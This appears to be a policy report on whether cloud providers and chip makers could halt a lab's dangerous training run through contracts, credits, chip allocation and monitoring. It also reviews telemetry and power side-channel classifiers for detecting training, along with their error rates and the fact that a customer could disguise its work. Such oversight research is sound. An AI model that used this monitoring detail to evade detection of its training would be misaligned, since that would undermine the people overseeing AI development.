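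Labs have since become less dependent on one type of chip. Anthropic, for example, uses chips from Amazon, Google and Nvidia. The FTC staff wrote that Google's chips were available only through its own cloud, but Cape Fear Advisors later found a separate company that bought some of them and leases them to Anthropic. A smaller lab may not be able to afford engineers to work with several types of chip, so an investor that pays in credits for its own chips could still make the lab dependent on them.

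### Credits and exclusivity in the test case

Suppose the provider pays its $600 million in three yearly instalments of $200 million. The first covers 167 days of rent, so the founder can finish his 90-day run before the second is due. Withholding the second instalment would affect only his next model.

Monthly credits would give the provider a better chance of stopping the run. If it issued $36 million every 30 days and learned of the test result on day 45, it could withhold the credits due on day 60. The founder would then need $36 million in cash for the last 30 days. He could pay with money raised from other investors, but if he depended on the credits, the run might stop. Under contracts like those CoreWeave signed, the provider would first have to send notices and wait for the bill to become overdue.

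The contract would also have to give the provider grounds to withhold an instalment. It could make each instalment depend on the lab sharing its safety tests or pausing after a dangerous result. Tying instalments to commercial milestones does not help, and can make matters worse if the lab has to keep growing to get paid.

Exclusivity could prevent the founder from resuming the run elsewhere. If the contract let the provider suspend the run on safety grounds and kept exclusivity in force during the suspension, he could not legally load his checkpoint on a competitor's machines. Competition law might limit such a clause. If the provider stopped the service in breach of contract, a court would probably release the lab from exclusivity.

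A founder would presumably refuse that clause unless he needed the money badly. The provider may lose it later anyway, since OpenAI bargained away Microsoft's exclusivity as it grew. A provider would therefore have the most power over a lab when the lab is small and short of cash, probably years before its models are dangerous.

### When the lab's setback is the supplier's loss

Stopping a training run costs a provider more than rent if it owns part of the lab. In the last section's example of a GPU shortage, the provider gained $89 million by ending the founder's lease and finding a tenant who paid more. If it also owned the $600 million stake and the stop lowered the lab's value by 20 per cent, it would lose $120 million on the shares, for a net loss of $31 million.

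The sums are far larger for Amazon. A 10 per cent fall in Anthropic's first-day closing price would cost Amazon about $19 billion, compared with average minimum cloud spending of $11 billion a year. In the first quarter of 2026, about $16.8 billion of Amazon's pre-tax income came from a higher valuation of its Anthropic investment, according to The Next Web's *Amazon's best quarter in years*. A lower valuation could reduce Amazon's reported profit in the same way, and stock-market investors would notice.

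Amazon and Google also earn commissions when their cloud customers buy Claude. In 2025, these came to roughly 16 cents per dollar of those sales, according to Business Standard's *Anthropic IPO prospectus lays bare deep dependence on Big Tech partners* (2026). A delay to the next model would cost them commissions as well.

A stake can also give the provider a reason to intervene. If the founder's model caused a disaster that bankrupted the lab, the provider would lose its entire $600 million stake. Considering the shares alone, losing $120 million to stop the run would be worthwhile if it removed a bankruptcy risk of more than 20 per cent. For most dangers, a provider would probably put the risk much lower. It might also expect to profit from the dangerous capability, because a model that is good at finding security flaws is valuable to companies that want to fix them.

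A supplier that owns part of a lab may also gain when that lab loses customers. If Amazon stopped an Anthropic run and customers moved to OpenAI, Amazon's stake in OpenAI could gain value. Google's own Gemini models might benefit if Google stopped a run. Both companies sell AI that competes with Anthropic's (Lichtenberg 2026, *Amazon and Google will own nearly 30% of Anthropic after today’s IPO*). These interests reduce a supplier's losses from stopping a run, but they also make its motive suspect, as SpaceX's rivalry with Anthropic would if SpaceX stopped one.

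An equity stake does not necessarily stop a supplier from speaking up, since Amazon raised a warning about an Anthropic model in June 2026. But a supplier gives up much less by speaking up than by switching off machines, and Amazon could give the warning without a special clause in the computing contract.

### OpenAI's shares in CoreWeave

In March 2025, CoreWeave agreed to give OpenAI $350 million of CoreWeave shares, the reverse of a credit-for-equity deal. The shares were part of OpenAI's first large contract with CoreWeave, for up to $11.9 billion of computing, so they worked much like a 3 per cent discount.

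The shares give OpenAI a small interest in CoreWeave's success but little influence over the company. They amounted to less than 2 per cent of CoreWeave when it went public, far too few to outvote its management. If CoreWeave cut OpenAI off and CoreWeave's share price halved, OpenAI would lose $175 million of the shares' original value, but it would probably care much more about losing the machines.

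CoreWeave could have issued the shares in stages, each subject to safety conditions, as a cloud investor can with credits. The sums would be too small to restrain a determined founder. At the same 3 per cent, the founder's lab would receive about $39 million of shares over a three-year lease, or roughly a month's rent.

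## Nvidia's and AMD's control over who gets chips

Nvidia and AMD have little control over their chips once they have sold them. In the test case, the founder's 20,000 GPUs would keep running even if Nvidia never dealt with him or his provider again. A chip maker could try to withdraw software licences or technical support, but its main power is over future deliveries. According to press reports, Nvidia has also tried to control which customers some cloud providers rent its chips to.

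### What a chip maker can withdraw after a sale

Code that trains AI models on Nvidia GPUs relies on CUDA, Nvidia's software for running calculations on its chips. For years, Nvidia's standard CUDA licence has let the company terminate it if a user breaks the terms and does not fix the breach within 30 days of notice. Nvidia may also terminate the licence if it decides that continued use is no longer commercially viable. The terms mostly concern matters like copying and reverse engineering. Nvidia warns in them that it has not tested the software for systems whose failure could endanger lives, but they do not forbid training a dangerous model.

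Suppose Nvidia found a breach anyway and gave notice on day 45 of the run. The licence would end on day 75, and the founder would then have to stop using CUDA. But CUDA does not check online for a valid licence, so the run would continue unless a court ordered him to stop. (Nvidia's software for sharing one GPU among several virtual machines does check, and slows down without a licence, but a lab that rents whole machines doesn't need it.) AMD has even less to withdraw, because it publishes most of its equivalent software under open-source licences.

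Nvidia also says it cannot switch off its chips remotely. Its chief security officer, David Reber, wrote in August 2025 that the chips have no kill switches and should not have any, because attackers could exploit them.

Withholding repairs and spare parts would work too slowly to stop the run. Even if one GPU in ten needed replacing each year, the founder's cluster would lose only about 250 of its 20,000 GPUs in the last 45 days of the run, and the provider probably keeps some spares.

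Refusing to deliver more chips would take even longer to affect a lab, because old chips stay useful. Nvidia points out that customers still train models on its A100, which it introduced in 2020. A lab that could not get new chips would fall behind its competitors, but it could keep training on its old ones for years.

### How Nvidia chooses among buyers

When demand exceeds supply, Nvidia has to decide whose orders to fill first. Its chief executive, Jensen Huang, told investors in February 2024 that the company tries to allocate chips "fairly" and avoids sending them to customers whose data centres are not ready. That leaves a lot to Nvidia's judgement. Later that year, Oracle's chairman, Larry Ellison, said that he and Elon Musk had begged Huang for more GPUs over dinner.

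Competitors have accused Nvidia of using this discretion to punish disloyal customers. In 2024, Jonathan Ross, who then ran the rival chip maker Groq, told the Wall Street Journal that buyers were afraid Nvidia would delay their orders if it heard they had met him. The US Justice Department was also reportedly looking into complaints that Nvidia penalised customers who bought other companies' chips. Nvidia replied that it wins on merit and that customers can choose whatever suits them best. Such complaints would be hard to prove because a delayed order can have many causes. For the same reason, Nvidia could quietly delay an order over safety concerns without having to defend its reasons.

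Nvidia's treatment of Chinese customers is the best evidence that a chip maker can influence which customers a cloud provider serves. In early November 2026, the Financial Times reported that Nvidia had told its cloud partners to sell at least 51 per cent of their services to non-Chinese companies. The rule covered only new contracts, and Nvidia's sales staff passed it on verbally, according to *Nvidia tells cloud partners to cap Chinese business at 49%, FT reports* (Stan, 2026). Nvidia neither confirmed nor denied the report.

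Some companies that sell Nvidia's chips told GPU clouds that they would supply no chips if any of the capacity went to Chinese firms, according to a CNBC report summarised by Stan (2026) in *Nvidia sellers reportedly bar neoclouds from renting to Chinese firms*. A US rule that had taken effect a week earlier requires a licence only for covered overseas data centres that provide significant computing capacity to Chinese companies, as Singh explains in *Nvidia chip sellers warn neoclouds against serving Chinese firms*. The sellers were therefore refusing business that the rule allowed.

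A chip maker could similarly refuse to supply clouds that serve the founder. But Nvidia's rule did not affect existing contracts, so a similar rule would leave the founder's lease in place. The sellers were also responding to existing government restrictions on this trade, and they risked legal trouble if they misjudged those restrictions. Nvidia would not face that risk for supplying a cloud that rents to the founder.

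A ban of this kind is also hard to enforce once chips are on the market. Prosecutors have charged several senior employees of the server maker Super Micro with smuggling about $2.5 billion of Nvidia servers into China, despite US export controls. Since the new rule took effect, resellers have offered thousands of Nvidia's B300 chips for sale, and Asian data centres have been looking for American tenants. The founder could approach these resellers and data centres, though he might not find 20,000 chips in one place.

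Nvidia could also informally press the founder's current provider by hinting that the provider's next chip order depended on cutting him off. GPU clouds rely on Nvidia for money as well as chips. CoreWeave's shares rose 22 per cent on the day Huang returned as chief executive after a brief absence in November, according to Asianet Newsable's *CRWV, NBIS And IREN Rally In A 'Good Day' For Neoclouds*. But under a contract like OpenAI's, the provider would have no right to stop the run. If Nvidia knowingly persuaded it to break the contract, the lab could sue both companies.

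### The AI Compute Partnership

In July 2026, Nvidia announced a programme, which the press calls the AI Compute Partnership, to support clouds that rent to AI start-ups and other companies that struggle to finance computing. Nvidia promises to pay for part of a new data centre's capacity if nobody else rents it, which guarantees the cloud a minimum revenue and reassures its lenders. Nvidia receives a share of the revenue above that minimum in return, on top of what it earns from selling the chips. The first partners included Sharon AI, which planned to deploy up to 40,000 GPUs, and Firmus, which was building a campus in Indonesia for up to 170,000.

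The Wall Street Journal later reported that Nvidia had told some partners they could lease the GPUs only to customers it approved. Nvidia reportedly also wanted them to spread capacity across several smaller AI companies instead of giving most of it to one large customer. Some partners objected that they should choose their own customers. According to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia denies pausing AI cloud commitments initiative after reported partner backlash*, the Journal also reported that Nvidia had paused some of the deals, partly because of the objections and partly because staff worried about antitrust law.

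Nvidia denied that it had paused the programme and said the business model was "still in place and continues to evolve due to high demand". It did not say in that statement whether it approves tenants, so the evidence for the approval right is the Journal's report. Nvidia's July announcement mentioned neither tenant approval nor safety.

If the report is accurate, tenant approval is the closest thing a chip maker has to a veto over a lab. Refusing to sell chips to a cloud would hurt all the cloud's customers. With tenant approval, Nvidia could block only the founder, even from using chips it had already sold. A lab refused by one cloud can try another, but Nvidia supplies them all and could refuse the lab at every partner at once.

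In the test case, the founder already has a lease, so he would finish his run unless Nvidia could withdraw its approval after a tenant had started using the chips. The Journal's account, as summarised by Tom's Hardware, does not suggest that it could. Approval would matter more if his own provider had cut him off and he needed a new cluster. He would take half of Sharon AI's GPUs, so Nvidia might reject him simply for being too large.

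He could also avoid the programme altogether, since most of Nvidia's chips probably go to buyers outside it. By late October, Nvidia's commitments under these agreements had fallen to $32 billion from $36 billion three months earlier, according to Asianet Newsable's *Nvidia Signals AI Financing Flywheel Will Continue, But ‘Disciplined’*. The agreements typically last six years, so the commitments average little more than $5 billion a year. Nvidia's data-centre business brought in $107.6 billion in the October quarter alone, according to Observer's *Even Nvidia’s Rivals Are Buying Jensen Huang’s Rubin Chips* (2026).

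### What a veto would cost Nvidia

The revenue guarantee reduces what a cloud would lose by refusing a tenant, but it passes part of the loss to Nvidia. Nvidia has not published the percentages, so suppose it guarantees 40 per cent of the rent on a 20,000-GPU cluster and takes 10 per cent of any rent above that. If the founder rents the whole cluster for $438 million a year, Nvidia gets about $26 million and the cloud keeps about $412 million.

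| Over one year | The cloud receives | Nvidia receives or pays |
|---|---|---|
| The founder rents the cluster | $412 million | Receives $26 million |
| Nvidia rejects him, and a similar tenant arrives after 60 days | $347 million | Receives $19 million |
| Nvidia rejects him, and nobody else comes | $175 million | Pays $175 million |

In a shortage, rejecting the founder would cost Nvidia about $7 million and the cloud about $65 million, which helps explain why the clouds wanted to choose their own tenants. If no other tenant came, Nvidia would be about $200 million worse off, though it could recover some of the value by using the idle machines for its own research.

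In 2025, Nvidia gave CoreWeave a simpler guarantee by promising to buy its unsold capacity. According to Converge Digest, the promise is an order under a master services agreement the companies signed in April 2023, and it runs until 13 April 2032. The order is worth $6.3 billion, or about $960 million a year if spread evenly over the term, which is more than twice the founder's rent.

CoreWeave could therefore refuse the founder a new lease and still expect someone to pay for the machines. It is less clear whether Nvidia would have to pay for machines that CoreWeave had rented out and then taken back, since the agreement covers unsold capacity. Published descriptions of the deal do not mention any right for Nvidia to approve CoreWeave's customers.

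### What the chip makers' investments depend on

Nvidia also invests in the labs that use its chips. By August 2026, it had announced investments of nearly $50 billion in leading AI labs, according to Fortune (2026). In some of its deals, Nvidia provides the money only as the other company installs chips. These installations are usually measured in gigawatts of electrical power, and at the ratio planned for the Firmus campus, a gigawatt is enough for about 470,000 GPUs.

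In September 2025, Nvidia announced that it intended to invest up to $100 billion in OpenAI, in stages, as OpenAI deployed ten gigawatts of Nvidia systems. This arrangement would have given Nvidia a chance to withhold money at each stage. In February 2026, Nvidia instead agreed to put $30 billion into OpenAI's funding round.

In October 2025, AMD gave its customer OpenAI a warrant, or right, to buy up to 160 million AMD shares at one cent each. OpenAI can buy the first shares when it deploys its first gigawatt of AMD chips, and the rest as it expands to six gigawatts. AMD's share price also has to reach certain targets, up to $600 for the last portion, and OpenAI has to meet technical and commercial milestones. At $600 a share, the whole warrant would be worth $96 billion. The warrant therefore gives OpenAI a far stronger reason to care about its supplier's terms than the $350 million of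 shares it received from CoreWeave.

| Deal | Maximum | What it depends on |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia's 2025 plan for OpenAI | $100 billion | Each gigawatt of Nvidia systems deployed |
| AMD's warrant for OpenAI | 160 million AMD shares | AMD chips deployed, AMD's share price, and OpenAI's technical and commercial milestones |
| Nvidia's option on shares in IREN, a GPU cloud | $2.1 billion | Chip deployment and regulatory conditions |
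| Nvidia's guarantees for OpenAI's planned campus in Ohio | $105 billion | Completion of each building, then a default by the tenant |

None of these published conditions concerns the safety of the models. A pause in training would not necessarily stop OpenAI from meeting them, because it could use AMD's chips to serve customers while it investigated a dangerous result. But a longer pause that led OpenAI to postpone its next data centre would also delay its AMD shares.

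Nvidia made a similar commercial deal with Anthropic in November 2025, agreeing to invest up to $10 billion while Anthropic agreed to use up to a gigawatt of computing on Nvidia systems. Nvidia's stake in xAI became a stake in SpaceX after SpaceX absorbed the lab. Dina (2026), in *Nvidia OpenAI backstop halved as 13F reveals its stakes*, reports that Nvidia disclosed a holding in SpaceX in August. Nvidia has already paid for those shares, so it has no instalment to withhold.

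Nvidia has invested in two of the younger labs, Safe Superintelligence and Thinking Machines. Thinking Machines announced in March 2026 that it would deploy at least a gigawatt of Nvidia systems and that Nvidia had made a further investment. Nvidia's control over deliveries of that size might be one of the few outside constraints on a lab whose founder can outvote the rest of the board. To use that control, Nvidia would have to be willing to miss its own sales targets.

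### Whether investments make a refusal less likely

These investments probably make Nvidia less likely to refuse to supply a lab, although its income from chip sales matters more. A 10 per cent fall in the value of its announced lab investments would cost it about $5 billion, while its gross profit in the October quarter was about $87 billion. Nvidia expects AI labs to account for about a quarter of its business next year, so it has a strong reason to stay on good terms with them.

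Nvidia's guarantees for the Ohio campus give it another reason not to withhold chips from OpenAI. *Who Pays First* (Perera, 2026) reports that the guarantees cover nine buildings and that the first should take effect in the financial year that begins in January 2028. After that, if Nvidia withheld chips and OpenAI could no longer pay its rent, Nvidia might have to compensate the landlord for a default it had helped to cause. Nvidia would have time to react, though, because a payment requires notices, a cure period and a check of the claim.

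Refusing a customer costs Nvidia much less during a shortage. If another buyer takes the founder's next order at the same price, Nvidia loses almost nothing. If no one replaces a $1 billion order, it loses about $750 million in gross profit, at its recent margin of about 75 per cent. Nvidia has also committed about $390 billion to secure future supplies, up from $279 billion three months earlier, and in a glut it would need all the sales it could get to pay for them.

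Colette Kress, Nvidia's chief financial officer, has argued that the company's risk is limited because its equipment is "fungible and durable" and can serve other customers. She meant to reassure investors about labs that could not pay, but her argument also implies that Nvidia's risk would be limited if it chose not to supply a lab.

Kress also told analysts on a November call that Nvidia was looking closely at which types of companies to support financially. Help with land, power and buildings would probably be among its top priorities, according to Observer's *Nvidia’s Colette Kress Signals the End of No-Strings A.I. Financing* (2026). The investment firms that Nvidia has recruited to finance data centres will assess the customer, demand, use of the machines, cash flow and resale value. None of these criteria is a safety test, though a safety disaster could affect several of them.

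Nvidia considers some non-commercial reasons for refusing a customer. When its board reinstated Huang, it created a committee of independent directors to oversee export controls and national security, according to Business Today's *NVIDIA reinstates Jensen Huang as CEO after board review*. A foreign customer's model that could help design weapons might fall within the committee's remit, but an American founder who broke no law probably would not. Huang is also unlikely to refuse chips over a disputed danger. In June 2025, he said he disagreed with almost everything Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, says about AI, including his warnings about its risks.

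A refusal by AMD would be even less effective. AMD used its warrant to win OpenAI, a large customer, from Nvidia, and if AMD stopped deliveries, OpenAI could place its next order with Nvidia. Nvidia would also lose business to AMD if it alone refused to sell, and labs that can train on Google's or Amazon's chips don't need either company.

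## What a provider can see of a customer's training run

To stop a dangerous run, a supplier has to learn of the danger in time. A cloud provider can tell from its own records how large a run is, but not whether the model is dangerous, and its contract may forbid it from inspecting the run closely.

### What each kind of service reveals

The more of the software a provider runs, the more it can see.

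| Service | What the provider can see | What it normally can't see |
|---|---|---|
| Hosted AI platform, where the provider runs the training software | Job settings, error logs, amounts of data; technically also the data and weights, unless the customer encrypts them | Tests the customer runs elsewhere |
| Virtual machine | Machine type, hours, network traffic, storage, how busy the processors are | The customer's code and data, which the provider's policies put off limits |
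| Bare metal | Number and model of chips, hours, power, network traffic, hardware faults | Anything inside the customer's operating system, including the names of jobs |
| Whole data centre that the customer runs itself | Total power and cooling, traffic leaving the building | What any single machine is doing |

In each case the provider also knows who pays the bill. Heim and colleagues note that customers can fake much of their identifying information, but can hardly alter the billing records that show which machines they rented and for how long. The founder has signed a $1.3 billion lease, so the provider knows who he is.

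A provider would find it hard to overlook a training run on 20,000 Nvidia H100s, a common training chip. Each H100 uses up to about 700 watts, so the run would need up to about 14 megawatts before counting cooling and the rest of the servers. That is most of the power at an average CoreWeave site.

Many providers keep detailed technical records anyway. Heim and colleagues interviewed six of them in 2023 and 2024 and found that they often collected data on network traffic and how busy the chips were, mainly to improve their services. *The Energy Cost of Execution-Idle in GPU Clusters* (2026) shows how detailed such records can be. It used 162 gigabytes of readings, collected over 31 days from a large academic cluster, and matched each GPU's activity, second by second, to the name and number of the job it was running. The matching relied on records from the cluster's scheduler, the software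 that assigns jobs to machines. A bare-metal customer typically runs its own scheduler, so its provider wouldn't have the job names.

Chips also contain counters that record how many instructions they have carried out. A provider may need the chip maker's software to read the counters, and on bare-metal servers the customer decides what software runs.

### What encryption hides

Customers can encrypt their stored files and the data they send over the network, and keep the keys themselves. But a chip ordinarily has to decrypt data before it can compute with it. Confidential computing protects the data at that stage by processing it in a sealed part of the hardware that the provider's staff and software can't read. AWS, Microsoft and Google all offer it, according to *Compute Monitoring* (Lu, 2025), a law journal article on cloud privacy. In AWS's version, staff can do maintenance only through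 a restricted set of commands that don't give access to customer data.

These measures can hide the lab's code, training data, weights and test results, but the provider can still see how many machines the lab rents, how long it uses them, how much electricity they draw and how much data passes between them.

Lu found no public sign that the leading providers examine the models their customers train. They monitor how customers use their machines for performance and security, and Amazon's policy is not to access customer content without consent unless the law requires it.

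### From machine-hours to training operations

A provider can estimate the size of a run from its own invoices. AI researchers measure training in operations, which are single calculations such as one multiplication or addition. The estimate needs four numbers:

total operations = number of chips × seconds of use × peak speed of one chip × utilisation

A chip's utilisation is the share of its peak speed that it achieves in practice. It is always well below 100 per cent, because chips spend time waiting for data, for each other and for restarts after failures.

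The founder's run uses 20,000 chips for 90 days, or about 156 billion chip-seconds. Suppose each chip has a peak speed of 10<sup>15</sup> operations per second, which is close to the H100's rated speed for the arithmetic most labs use in training. At full utilisation, the run would perform about 1.6 × 10<sup>26</sup> operations. At 34 per cent utilisation, the figure Heim and colleagues use in an example, it would perform about 5.3 × 10<sup>25</sup>, half of them by day 45.

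The estimate depends a good deal on the assumed chip speed. In their example, 60,000 H100s running for 90 days perform 10<sup>26</sup> operations, which implies a peak speed of about 6.3 × 10<sup>14</sup> operations per second per chip. At that speed, the founder's run would take 3.3 × 10<sup>25</sup> operations. At either speed, the run stays below 10<sup>26</sup>, the level at which a 2023 US executive order, since revoked, required developers to report their runs to the government. With chips twice as fast as the H100, it would just exceed that level. The provider knows which chips it has installed, so its main uncertainty is utilisation.

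Heim and colleagues call this kind of estimate compute accounting. Billing records give an upper limit, because the customer can't have used more computing than it rented. Measurements of power, memory traffic or the chips' own counters can make the estimate more accurate. But the total doesn't show how the customer used it. The same 20,000 chips could have been used to train one large model or ten small ones, or to answer users' questions half the time.

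If the lab saves its checkpoints on the provider's storage, the provider could make a reasonable guess at the model's size and the amount of text used to train it without opening a file. Labs often keep both secret. A checkpoint often takes up about 14 bytes for each of the model's weights, including the extra numbers the training software needs to resume. A 5.6-terabyte checkpoint would therefore suggest a model with 400 billion weights. Training takes roughly six operations per weight for each token (a word or part of a word) of text, so 5.3 × 10<sup>25</sup> operations would correspond to about 22 trillion tokens. The estimate would be far off for the many models that use only some of their weights at a time.

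### Telling training from other work

A provider may be able to recognise a large training run without any special technique. Heim and colleagues expected frontier training to stand out because it uses tens of thousands of chips under steady high load, with regular patterns of communication between the chips and little traffic to the outside world. They suggested asking customers to declare what they were running and using automatic classifiers to check the declarations. Earlier classifiers had distinguished between types of AI model with 95 per cent accuracy, but mostly on workloads that the researchers had set up themselves. Heim and colleagues warned that even a 5 per cent error rate might be too high if each error meant reporting an innocent customer to a regulator.

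Several experiments in 2026 did better. Rahman and Tajdari (2026), in *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, used nine readings that Nvidia chips already provide, such as power, temperature and memory use, taken once a second. They collected data from 1,404 runs on nine GPU models and trained a classifier to distinguish AI training from other work. The classifier was right 98.2 per cent of the time and misclassified about 3 per cent of other work as training.

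Those readings come from software on the machine, so a provider has to trust whoever controls it. Gargiulo and Kulp (2026), in *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, avoided this problem by clamping a probe around the power cables of a single Nvidia H200. From 930 five-second recordings of 17 language models and 25 kinds of non-AI work, their classifier distinguished training, inference and other computing with 97 per cent accuracy on models that were not in its training data.

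In November, *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (Kimpson, 2026) tested a method closer to checking a customer's declaration. Kimpson recorded the current of an H200 while it did permitted work (answering requests or standing idle), then looked for departures from those recordings. The method flagged at least 99.9 per cent of the five-second windows that contained training and raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of permitted work. At that rate, a 20,000-GPU cluster with a separate monitor on every GPU would produce more than 2,000 false alarms an hour.

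A provider would presumably combine readings from many GPUs, since a large run occupies thousands at once and is easier to recognise than activity on one. But none of these three experiments measured more than eight GPUs together, and Kimpson's model had only 168 million weights. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (2026) considers a whole data centre, but its power readings come from a mathematical model, not a real site. All of these methods can fail, particularly if the customer tries to disguise its work.

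The distinction between training and inference may also matter less in future. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) argues that the two could become harder to tell apart as they converge. Labs already train models partly by having them generate answers and rewarding the good ones, so some of the work in a training run is inference.

The founder has no reason to disguise his run, because he rented the machines to train a large model. A classifier would be more useful to the provider after the founder had agreed to a pause. The provider could then use it to check whether the cluster was serving customers, as he claimed, or had gone back to training.

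### Why size does not show danger

If the founder continued the run after the test result on day 45, nothing the provider can measure from outside would change. The cluster would use about as much power on day 46 as on day 44, and its chips would exchange about as much data.

A provider could still use its estimates of a training run's size to decide which few customers to question. Heim and colleagues expect new capabilities, and the risks that come with them, to appear first in models trained with a great deal of computing. But two runs of the same size can produce very different models, for example if one lab removes detailed virology papers from its training data and another adds more. A lab can also give an existing model a new skill with a short extra round of training, which may be too small to stand out in the provider's records.

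Safeguards are just as hard to detect from outside. A lab can train its model to refuse dangerous requests, restrict who can use it, or guard the weights against theft without changing its electricity use. Even if a provider could confirm that the lab had run a particular safety test, it would still need to see the result and know whether the test was good.

### What CoreWeave's contracts let it look at

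The technical limits matter less if the contract forbids the provider to look. Section 4(a) of CoreWeave's contract with OpenAI bars CoreWeave from accessing, intercepting, using or sharing anything OpenAI stores or creates on the machines, except as required by law or a binding official demand. Section 3(c) bars it from trying to work out OpenAI's source code or algorithms. Under another clause, CoreWeave has "no obligation (or right)" to assess the data for legal problems.

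Section 4(i) also restricts the records described above. CoreWeave may collect statistics only about its own performance, such as uptime, error rates, security events and "capacity utilization", and these must not reveal OpenAI's data or confidential information. CoreWeave could probably record that the machines were busy, which would help it check a promise to leave them idle. But if it ran a classifier to find out what they were running, or estimated the model's size from its checkpoints, OpenAI could argue that CoreWeave had broken the contract.

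The confidentiality rules cover what CoreWeave learns "through inspection or observation" as well as what OpenAI tells it. A CoreWeave technician who noticed something alarming while replacing a part could tell colleagues who needed to know, but generally not anyone outside the company.

CoreWeave has more freedom under its contract with Meta. Section 6(c) allows it to monitor Meta's use of the service and compile statistics about that use, as long as they don't include Meta's data. It can use the statistics for any internal business purpose, provided that they do not identify Meta or its confidential information. CoreWeave could meet that condition in a study of average demand across many customers, but would have trouble meeting it in a decision about one customer's training run, which has to identify the customer.

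CoreWeave can also look at Meta's data when providing the service requires it. A separate clause, on disclosure to governments, mentions access to information to investigate "credible and identifiable security risks" to CoreWeave's network and to deal with fraud or technical problems. Like CoreWeave's right to suspend Meta's service, this clause could cover a model that attacked CoreWeave's network but not one that was dangerous because of its abilities in biology.

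| | OpenAI's contract | Meta's contract |
|---|---|---|
| Reading the customer's data | Only where the law or a binding official demand requires it | Also where necessary to provide the service |
| Statistics | Only on CoreWeave's own performance | Also on how the customer uses the service |
| Main limit on statistics | Must not reveal OpenAI's data or confidential information | Must not contain Meta's data; internal use must not identify Meta |

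### Other ways to find out

The simplest way for a provider to learn of a dangerous test result is for the lab to report it, but neither contract's public text requires this. OpenAI has to notify CoreWeave within 72 hours of learning of a security incident that affects CoreWeave's systems or confidential information, which would not cover a worrying test result. OpenAI also has to warn CoreWeave if it expects to be unable to pay its bills within the next four months. CoreWeave could ask future customers for a similar warning about dangerous capabilities, so that it would not have to monitor the run. The founder might still conceal the result, but he would then be breaking a specific promise.

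If the founder kept quiet, staff who objected could tell the provider, but at considerable risk, since most have signed confidentiality agreements. California's frontier AI law, signed in 2025, protects certain employees who report catastrophic risks to the authorities or to managers with the power to act, but it does not mention cloud providers. It also applies only to developers that train models with more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations, which the founder's run would not reach.

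The provider would have to be careful with such a tip. It would hear one side of an internal dispute, perhaps from someone with a grudge. OpenAI's contract exempts information that CoreWeave "rightfully" receives from others without restriction, and a leak by an employee bound to secrecy might not qualify. The provider could ask the founder, but that might expose the source.

Outside evaluators, which test models for dangerous capabilities, have better evidence. The lab usually decides what access they get and what they may publish, so the provider would need the lab's agreement to receive their results. A contract could name an evaluator and let it tell the provider only whether the model had crossed an agreed threshold. The provider would learn what it needed without seeing the weights or the details of the test.

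Published information usually comes too late to help a provider decide whether to stop a training run. Many labs release a new model with a system card, which reports what the model can do and how the lab tested it. By then the training run is over, and a lab that keeps a model for its own use may never publish a system card. Anyone can test a model once it is on sale, including a provider that offers it to its own cloud customers, but the safeguards on a released model may hide capabilities that remain in the lab's internal version. System cards and tests of released models are therefore more useful to a provider deciding whether to accept a lab's next order.

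### The case against closer monitoring

Labs have good reason to resist monitoring by their suppliers, some of which are also their competitors. A competing supplier would benefit from knowing the approximate size of an unreleased model, even if it had collected the data for safety reasons. A monitoring system that could read weights or training data would also give thieves another way to steal them.

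Lu also objects on constitutional grounds to the US government requiring providers to monitor customers. The Fourth Amendment restricts government searches, including some that companies carry out on the government's behalf, and customers who encrypt their data have a strong claim to expect privacy. Lu argues that forcing providers to write software to break that encryption would probably also violate their First Amendment right to free speech, because US courts have treated code as expression.

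Most of this objection does not apply to a provider acting on its own initiative, because a private company checking whether customers follow its terms is not normally carrying out a government search. The customer's protection comes mainly from its contract and from data-protection and trade-secret law, and a lab can give up some of that protection for a lower price or earlier delivery. A provider that monitored too much might lose customers to one that promised not to monitor them.

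Supporters of monitoring reply that it need not involve the customer's code or data. Lu thinks it is probably constitutional for the government to require reports of plain facts, such as the amount of computing used or the length of a run. Heim and colleagues consider direct access to code and data unacceptable, and suggest that providers could report to the government only when they have reasonable grounds to suspect a violation. Business records can provide some of the information an inquiry needs, as they did when Microsoft reviewed a customer's use of its cloud in 2025.

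A provider still can't tell from plain records what the lab's tests found. Confidential computing might eventually help, because the sealed hardware that hides a customer's data can also certify selected facts about it. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) describes how customers could prove specific facts about their work to a provider or regulator while keeping the rest private. For example, a lab could prove that a particular checkpoint got a particular score on a particular safety test.

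In 2024, Heim and colleagues pointed out that nobody had fully validated these techniques in commercial use. The founder would also have to agree to provide such proofs, preferably before he knew the results. Because a lab could choose tests its model was sure to pass, the contract would have to specify which tests to run, how often, and what score would require a pause.

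## Whether suppliers' safety commitments cover their customers' training

A supplier that has no contractual right to stop a dangerous run may still have made public promises about dangerous models. Microsoft, Amazon, Google, Nvidia, Meta and xAI have all done so in frontier safety frameworks. But these promises cover only the models each company builds itself, not those its customers train on its machines.

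### Which models the frameworks cover

Microsoft's *Frontier Governance Framework* (2026) covers Microsoft's own ("first party") models. Microsoft tests these models on general benchmarks during training and several times afterwards. If the scores suggest a dangerous capability, its staff examine the model more closely and rate the risk as low, medium, high or critical. Microsoft also tests another company's model if Microsoft itself retrains it with more than a third of the computing used to train the original.

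In the test case, this exception means Microsoft would have to test the founder's finished model if it took the model over and retrained it for a week on the same 20,000 GPUs, but not if the founder trained it for 90 days on Microsoft's cloud. When Microsoft doesn't know how much computing went into the original model, it uses a fixed threshold of a third of 10<sup>25</sup> operations. The founder's cluster would perform that many in less than six days, at the speed and utilisation assumed in the last section.

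Amazon's *Frontier Model Safety Framework* covers models "developed by Amazon" and mentions AWS mainly to describe how well it protects data and machines. Amazon's *Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework*, a report to the OECD on the company's practices, describes Amazon as "both a developer and deployer of AI", but neither word covers renting Anthropic the machines to train Claude. Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety* page likewise describes the company's own safety framework, last revised in April 2026, as protocols for "our most advanced AI models".

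The omission is most striking at xAI, whose current framework (xAI, 2026) does not mention tenants even though it took effect on 30 June, nearly eight weeks after SpaceX rented Colossus 1 to Anthropic. The framework lets xAI "temporarily fully shut down the relevant system" if leaving it on would make a risk materially more likely. Someone could read "system" to include a rented cluster, but the surrounding text is about xAI's own AI systems and their users.

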